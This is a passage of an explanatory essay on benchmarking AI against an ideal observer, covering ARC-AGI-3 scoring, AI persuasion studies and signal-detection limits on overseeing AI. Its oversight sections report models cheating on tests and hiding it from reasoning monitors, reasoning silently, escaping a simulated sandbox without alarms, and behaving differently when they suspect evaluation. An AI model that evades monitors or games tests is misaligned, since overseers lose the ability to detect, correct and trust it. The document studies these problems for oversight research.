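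The score depends on how many moves a player makes. *Memento 3* (2026), which presents an AI agent for these games, writes the score for one level as

min{1.15, (h/a)²}

where a is the AI's number of moves and h is the human baseline, the median number of moves among people who completed the level on their first attempt. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish counts as zero. Later levels carry more weight, and the total can't go above 100%.

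A typical person scores far below 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because people who got stuck on a level don't count towards that level's baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game that all ten testers finished and another that only two of twelve finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

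In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on an adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. An ideal player would remember everything it had seen and worked out, so the 30-point difference measures what the model loses through poor memory. The set-up can also change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up, with 81.2%, but behind it in ARC Prize's *Results*, with 97.72%. That table doesn't name the set-up, but its figures for other models match the adapted one.

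The score also stops rising long before play stops improving, because a model reaches the 115% cap on a level with only about 7% fewer moves than the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels in an adapted run and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Its best score was 99.9%. The 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached two months later is therefore almost no evidence that it plays better.

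### What an optimal number of moves would show

Suppose a level has four identical buttons, one of which opens the exit, and nothing shows which. An ideal player presses each untried button in turn and needs 2.5 presses on average. If the human baseline is 5 presses, a model that takes 4 and a model that plays ideally both get the maximum score for the level, even though the first uses 60% more presses than the ideal average.

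The shortest possible route is easier to calculate, but it isn't a fair benchmark because even an ideal player would usually need extra moves to find out how the game works. In the button example, the shortest route is one press, which a player who doesn't know the answer can match only by luck. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that maps the states a player can reach in a level, which the designers use to check that random play rarely wins. Where the map is complete, a standard search would also find the shortest route.

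ARC Prize had the same problem with its human baseline, which used to be the second-best player's count. In at least one level, players had to make a blind choice at the start that determined whether they could still reach the lowest count. Because the baseline rewarded luck, ARC Prize replaced it with the median. An ideal player's average count would allow for luck without lowering the standard to typical play.

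Researchers have begun to compare models with the best route anyone has found. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, tested four recent models on the 25 public games, with four ways of using a program that simulates the game. Every combination averaged at least 98.68%, so they turned to comparing numbers of moves, including against the best known routes. GPT-6.2 Sol finished with 6,626 moves. In an earlier version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5 had taken 6,641, 61% fewer than the human total. Both models may be close to ideal, or they may explore in similarly wasteful ways, and we can't tell which without knowing the optimum.

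To calculate the optimal number of moves for ARC-AGI-3, researchers would need a model that gives a probability for every game the designers might have made. Lehmann and colleagues point out that full Bayesian planning requires such a model, and their system does without one. The agent in *Memento 3* does part of this calculation. It discards every theory of the game that contradicts what it has seen and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the same result for games without randomness, but that result depends on the starting odds. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made each game unlike the others, so there is no obvious way to set those odds, and an optimal number of moves is still only a proposal.

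### How to run an evaluation with a known optimum

It is easier to design a test around a known optimum than to add one afterwards. Suppose evaluators want to measure how well a model combines weak pieces of evidence in a maintenance log:

1. They write a program that generates the logs. It makes a pump faulty half the time and produces 16 independent sensor readings, each with a d′ of 0.42 for telling faulty pumps from sound ones.
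2. They calculate the optimum. The readings combine like the pixels of the faint square, so the ideal observer's d′ is 0.42 × √16 = 1.68, which gives a score of 80%. They also simulate the ideal observer to check the formula.
3. They generate new logs for every test, so no model can have memorised them.
4. They give people and models the same readings and the same account of how the program works. If they prefer to keep the program secret, everyone learns from the same labelled examples. The ideal observer then has to learn from those examples too, starting from a stated prior.
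5. They make the task hard enough that the ideal observer makes errors. If it never did, several models might get perfect scores, and nobody could calculate an efficiency from them. They then repeat the test with more and fewer readings to see whether efficiency stays the same.
6. They calculate everyone's d′ from hits and false alarms, convert it to an efficiency, and report the uncertainty.

If the model is right 74% of the time and people 66%, and neither favours one answer, the model's efficiency is 0.59 and people's is 0.24. If the model's score comes from 1,000 logs, the 95% confidence interval for its efficiency is about 0.45 to 0.75. With 10,000 logs, it narrows to between 0.54 and 0.64.

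AI evaluators often skip the last step. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute notes that they commonly report a single average with no measure of uncertainty. Pilditch offers a tool that keeps testing until the score is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it would have cut the number of planned tests by 57–97% with little effect on the scores. It tests more cautiously when a model almost always fails, because a rare success may matter a great deal. But even a precise score can leave efficiency uncertain. Those trials used an interval five percentage points wide, which in the pump example would leave the model's efficiency anywhere between 0.46 and 0.74.

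Vision scientists have long followed all these steps with people. For AI, the closest examples are probably Guiomar and colleagues' button game and Qiu and colleagues' flight-booking test, both of which are research projects. No developer seems to report efficiency routinely when testing new models, so that part of the idea remains a proposal.

### Tools, long reasoning and prior knowledge

Tools that only calculate don't change the optimum, because the ideal observer already has unlimited computing power. A web search can change it by bringing in new evidence, so the ideal observer would need the same search results.

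The comparison with people is less robust, because the model may have tools that they lack. In one set-up with a code interpreter, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for an ARC-AGI-3 game, then added programs for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize warns that its human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad. An ideal player would still be a valid benchmark, because the programs used only what the model had seen in the game.

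*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that long reasoning is not penalized in ARC-AGI-3, where only moves in the game count. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning it could do, and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted set-up at every reasoning setting. On the standard set-up, the model probably used much of its reasoning to work out again what it had already understood.

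Evaluators should report cost along with scores, since two models with the same score may use very different amounts of computing. GPT-6.2 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 100%, but Sol's run in Lehmann and colleagues' study cost about $31, while the earlier Opus 5 run cost $2,986.

Prior knowledge is harder to control. New questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but it may still have trained on millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in an earlier test in the series, Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning without being told the code. A model with such knowledge could beat a supposedly ideal observer that starts with a less accurate prior.

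The people who build a set-up can also supply the knowledge. With one handmade set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out set-ups made for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer.

An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by inventing the facts, as ProteinWorld does with its made-up proteins. But the test then measures how well a model reasons from new evidence and leaves out the knowledge that makes many models useful.

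### Persuasion has a human baseline but no known optimum

For some capabilities, comparison with people is the best available measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy issues. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. To measure persuasion, the researchers took the change in rating and subtracted the change that followed a neutral chat.

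AI models moved opinion by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, even after 43 of the debaters had practised against it. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

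These results show that AI is more persuasive than the people tested, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better. The results also imply that the best possible persuader could move such an audience by at least 14 points. The only obvious upper bound is the end of the scale, which is 50 points away if listeners start at 50 on average.

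Calculating an exact optimum would require knowing, for each listener, the probability of every reply and change of mind after every possible message. The optimum would also depend on the goal, since the best persuader for changing an answer today may not be the best for changing it next year. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

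Evaluators can still learn where an AI's advantage comes from without knowing the optimum, by restricting the AI. When the AI had to match a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, which suggests that the AI had won mainly by delivering more information in the same number of exchanges.

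### Does efficiency on artificial tasks predict useful ability?

The best evidence that it does comes from training. Qiu and colleagues trained a language model on simulated flight booking, and it also got better at recommending hotels and products, though all these tasks involve learning what a customer likes.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues more broadly from the history of the series. Scores on the original test stayed low while models grew larger, then rose when models learned to reason before answering. Progress on its successor came as coding agents became commercially useful. But this is the designers' own interpretation, and AI improved at nearly everything during this period, so many other tests would show a similar pattern.

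There is also evidence that performance on artificial tasks can be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. The image classifiers that Peiris and colleagues tested were extremely inefficient in noise, although such networks can be very good at sorting photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The set-up caused part of that failure. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which is still below the estimated human average.

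Doing one part of a task well doesn't guarantee success at the whole. In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, automatically repairing the AI's simulation of each game made it much more accurate. Yet the AI scored 83% with automatic repairs and 88% when it chose when to request them. An accurate simulation can still miss the goal of the game. Each method had only one run, so the difference in scores may be partly luck.

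ARC Prize itself says that success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The same limitation applies to most tasks with a calculable optimum.

A direct test would measure many models' efficiency on several generated tasks, then check whether efficiency predicts success at real work better than percent correct does. Nobody seems to have published one. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which could make almost any measure look predictive. A stronger design would compare copies of the same model, some trained to weigh evidence efficiently, on work the training never covered.

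## What can an ideal observer show about the limits of overseeing AI?

An overseer is the person, team or model that judges whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. Evaluators can score an overseer much as they would score someone looking for a faint square in noise, because each action is either acceptable or not. The evidence may be the AI's output, a log of its actions, or its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. An ideal observer with the same evidence sets the limit on how well any overseer could do.

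### Three reasons for missing misconduct

An overseer can miss misconduct for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

- The evidence doesn't contain the answer. A log that lists the files an agent opened, but not what it copied, may look the same whether the agent stole data or did its job. An ideal observer would fail too, so the remedy is to gather more evidence.
- The evidence contains the answer, but the overseer uses it poorly, for example by skimming past a suspicious line. Training or assistance can help.
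- The evidence contains the answer, but working it out takes too much computation. A program's code determines whether it has a hidden flaw, yet finding the flaw may be as impractical as finding a small planted clique. The remedy is a faster method, or a rule that the AI must submit work that is easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify.

Suppose a reviewer correctly judges about 69% of the actions in a test with equal numbers of good and bad ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. If the ideal observer scores 73%, training can add only four points, and the developer should look for better evidence. If the ideal observer scores 98%, the reviewer's efficiency is about 0.06, and most of the errors are avoidable in principle. Giving the reviewer more time, or a monitoring program more computing power, would then help show whether the errors come from careless reading or from a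 problem that is too hard to work out.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection. It separates whether the relevant cues reach people in time from whether people notice them. Poor attention, motivation or training can make someone miss a cue that was on the screen.

### One bad action in 1,000

If misconduct is rare, even a sensitive overseer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are bad. An overseer with a d′ of 2 and an unbiased criterion, halfway between the averages for good and bad actions, catches 84% of the bad ones. It also flags 16% of the 999,000 good ones, so only about 0.5% of its alarms are real. If an ideal observer could reach a d′ of 4 with the same evidence, an unbiased criterion would let it catch 98% of the bad actions, but only about 4% of its alarms would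 be real.

A stricter criterion makes the alarms more believable but misses more of the bad actions:

| d′ | Good actions flagged | Bad actions caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% (unbiased) | 84% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 2.3% (unbiased) | 98% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 82% | 45% |

At a d′ of 2, the strictest criterion cuts false alarms from about 158,000 to 1,000 but raises missed bad actions from 159 to 862. At a d′ of 4, the observer misses only 181 bad actions at the same false alarm rate.

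As with the lamp, the best criterion depends on how common each state is and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio. In terms of the agent's actions, the overseer should raise an alarm when the evidence is more probable under misconduct than under good conduct by a factor of at least

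(share of good actions / share of bad actions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The unbiased criterion is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, it is best to flag an action only when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely under a bad action as under a harmless one. With this rule, the overseer with a d′ of 2 would catch only 44% of the bad actions, while the ideal observer would catch 92%.

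Percent correct is useless here, because an overseer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, instead multiplies the share of misconduct caught by the share of good conduct passed, so an overseer that approves everything scores zero. But the score still depends on the criterion. For a d′ of 2, it is 0.71 at the unbiased criterion and 0.14 at the strictest one in the table, so an overseer with a low score may still be able to tell good conduct from bad.

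The table also assumes Gaussian evidence. A false alarm rate of 0.1% depends on the far tail of the distribution, where real evidence may look quite different, so an evaluator should measure such rates directly. Even 10,000 good actions would produce only about ten false alarms at that rate, and the true rate could then be anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

### The best possible reader of an AI's reasoning

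Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define an ideal overseer for written reasoning. It reads the prompt and the chain of thought, and has to predict whether the output will show some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. It calculates

p(cheating | prompt, reasoning) = Σ p(output | prompt, reasoning) · p(cheating | prompt, output)

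where the sum runs over every output the AI might produce. If the AI goes on to cheat 30% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning, the ideal overseer gives a probability of 30%. It predicts honest code and is wrong on those 30%.

Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt raises this overseer's accuracy by at most

√(2I)

where I is the information that the reasoning adds about cheating, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 0.005 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. The limit rules out very little when there is much information. It reaches 100 points at half a nat, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question.

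A real monitor can fall short of this ideal by misjudging what the AI will do after such reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It can also misjudge whether the output counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, and suggest reducing it with more capable monitors and more computation. A developer can close the information gap completely by using the AI itself as the monitor, since it has the right probabilities for its own outputs, but it might still misjudge whether those outputs count as cheating.

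In Anwar and colleagues' set-up, whether the output is cheating depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal overseer that could see the output would gain nothing from the reasoning. Yet OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. One explanation is that real monitors have limited computing power, and a subtle flaw may take hours to find in the code but seconds to find if the reasoning mentions it. Another is that overseers often want to know about intent. The same wrong line of code could be sabotage or a mistake, and only the reasoning might show which. Anwar and colleagues do not analyze computing limits or intent.

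### Is the evidence disappearing?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives detailed results.

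Two of AISI's results concern evidence that may be missing from a model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a different team, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15–40 minutes. If a model can plan something without writing it down, even the best possible reader of its chain of thought may find no sign of the plan. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

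AISI's third result could reflect missing evidence or a weak monitor. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read only the log of their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused (64% of its runs), and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. For simpler escapes, the log may have looked like ordinary work, or it may have contained signs that the monitor misread. A useful check would be to give the same logs to a stronger monitor. If it caught more escapes without raising more false alarms, that would show that the logs had contained the evidence.

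In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by measuring how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Both abilities affect how much evidence reaches the overseer, so a better monitor of the same text wouldn't reverse the trend.

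Both are also indirect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared different kinds of control across twelve models. The ability to suppress content sometimes went with lower monitorability, but the ability to add content or change its style mostly went with higher monitorability. An overall score for control could therefore be misleading about monitorability. Earlier OpenAI research found that control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result on reinforcement learning.

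OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra provides more direct evidence. In a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. But OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that tell the model to evade monitoring. Such tests measure whether Astra can leave evidence out, not whether it does so unprompted. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

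### Putting the evidence back

If a model's written reasoning holds too little evidence, developers can use other sources. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, lists three: activations inside the model, its actions, and messages between AI systems. Developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried this with a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and keep the cheating out of its reasoning. They trained it further, rewarding reasoning that made its output easier to predict, without telling it what the monitor looked for. They used the same monitor before and after, so a better monitor can't explain the change. The last column converts their average rates to an approximate d′.

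| Model | Cheating caught | Other answers flagged | Monitor's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| Trained, with a penalty for changing what its reasoning leads to | 37% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 55% | 20% | 1.0 |

Before training, the monitor flagged cheating less often than other answers, so its verdicts were slightly worse than guessing. It caught the most cheating from the model trained without the penalty, but much of that was because it flagged more answers of every kind. Training the model to write longer reasoning didn't help much either. When the reasoning was about as long as in the second row, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

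Training also cut the share of answers that involved cheating from 86% to 27% in the version with the penalty. The remaining cheating may have been more obvious, so the rise in d′ may partly reflect a change in the kind of cheating rather than more evidence about the same behaviour. Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the improvement would last with further training or if the model adapted to the monitor.

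### Overseers that misjudge the evidence

Researchers can more easily attribute a failure to the overseer when they know that the evidence contains the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models oversee an assistant that recommended restaurants. The user might want good food and service on a budget, and each model saw the candidate restaurants and some customer reviews. Half of the recommendations were right. The others broke one of the user's requirements, and a review shown to the overseer always revealed the violation.

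The researchers varied whether the reviews named the restaurant, and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its answer, from none to a detailed list of checks. The five models caught 99–100% of the errors in every condition, even when the account was a confident list of checks. But longer accounts made some of them reject more correct recommendations. In the worst case, the share rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The three open-weight models accounted for most of the effect, and two Claude models barely changed.

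Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to a shift in the criterion. That is plausible, but hit rates so close to 100% can't rule out a loss of sensitivity as well. A test with errors that are harder to detect would show whether sensitivity also fell.

The experiment also shows how missing evidence and poor judgment can both contribute to errors. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that the overseer couldn't connect a review to a restaurant. Adding the names eliminated that reason and many of the false alarms, but some overseers still rejected correct work. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the list of candidates also gave each restaurant's price level, which was enough to tell whether the recommendation fitted the budget. A better overseer might not have needed the names, at least in that case.

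### Judges with an AI assistant

People can use AI advice to judge an AI's work, but then they have to judge the advice too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this as a second detection task, telling correct advice from incorrect. The result depends on how well people do this and how readily they accept advice in general.

Suppose an assistant gives the right verdict in 80% of cases, each with two possible verdicts, and a person can tell its good advice from its bad advice with a d′ of 1. If the person has no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, the final verdict is right only 69% of the time, less than if they accepted everything. With the best criterion, they reject advice only when it looks very doubtful, and reach 81%. Someone with a d′ of 2 could reach 89%. So telling people to be more sceptical of AI can make their decisions worse, and a person adds little unless they can recognise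 the assistant's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* also finds that people should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. It compares taking advice with combining independent verdicts from people and the AI. When the two were equally accurate, people taking advice could match the combined verdicts with less skill at recognising bad advice if they were neutral about accepting advice.

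People can be equally accurate with two different assistants and still make different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, such as accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether an assistant has changed how much evidence people demand. Suppose judges have a d′ of 2 with either of two assistants. With the first, they catch 93% of bad actions and wrongly flag 31% of good ones, and with the second, they catch 69% and wrongly flag 7%. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad actions, both groups are right 81% of the time. Over the agent's million actions, the first assistant leads to 67 misses and about 308,000 false alarms, and the second to 309 misses and about 67,000 false alarms.

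### When a model suspects a test

As with laboratory lies, a ceiling on an observer's performance in a test holds in real use only if the evidence is the same in both settings. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or write less about what it is doing. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. According to 凤凰网, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning in tests where OpenAI told them a monitor was watching.

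Suppose a model states its intention to misbehave in 80% of bad runs during tests and never in good ones. If that statement is the only evidence and good and bad runs are equally common, an ideal observer is right 90% of the time. If the model states its intention in only 30% of bad runs in real use, the limit falls to 65%. An overseer that reached the 90% limit in testing would then miss 70% of bad runs in real use. Testing could also make oversight look harder than it is, if the model hides its intentions when it thinks someone is watching but writes more freely in ordinary use.

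Discarding the suspicious runs doesn't solve this. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs remain, and if it misbehaves in 5% of those, evaluators have two cases to study. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. But the 96% doesn't show that the model changed its behavior that often, because considering that a run might be a test is weaker than believing it is one. Evaluators could vary the clues that suggest a test and compare the evidence, as OpenAI did by announcing the monitor.

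Experts interviewed by AISI disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave give meaningful evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. In the same review, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely work well for the systems of May 2026, but depend on properties that may not last.

### If nobody knows what misconduct looks like

To calculate a ceiling for real oversight, researchers would need the probability of every kind of misconduct and of the evidence it leaves, and nobody knows these. Anwar and colleagues point out that reading an AI's reasoning is appealing partly because it might reveal problems nobody thought to look for, which by definition have no labelled examples.

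Existing labels have gaps too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that AISI counted cheating on cybersecurity tests with an automated monitor, which may have missed cases. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases, so their answers were little help. An ideal observer built from such labels would predict the monitor's verdicts as well as possible, but it would treat any cheating the monitor missed as good conduct.

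This is a strong objection to any single figure for how well AI can be overseen, but a weaker one to narrower uses. Sensitivity doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so researchers can compare monitors without knowing the rate. If bad actions were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the overseer with a d′ of 4 and an unbiased criterion would still catch 98% of them, although only about one alarm in 2,300 would be real.

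Evaluators can also plant a known kind of misconduct, with known probabilities, and calculate the ceiling on how well any monitor could detect it. A low ceiling is a clear warning. If an ideal observer can't tell from the action log whether an agent copied a file, training won't enable a real monitor to tell either, so the log needs to record more. A high ceiling gives much weaker reassurance, because it covers only misconduct that the evaluators thought of, and a model can lower it by adapting its behavior.

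Developers can partly get around the missing labels by using the model's own probabilities to estimate how much information its written reasoning carries about its output as a whole. That amount is an upper limit on how much information the reasoning can carry about whether the output is misconduct. If it were close to zero, the reasoning would be nearly useless for predicting any kind of misconduct in the output, including kinds nobody had imagined. But the estimate that Anwar and colleagues use tends to be too low, so a small value doesn't prove that the reasoning is uninformative. A large value doesn't prove that oversight will work either, because the reasoning might reveal every detail of a program except the part that cheats.
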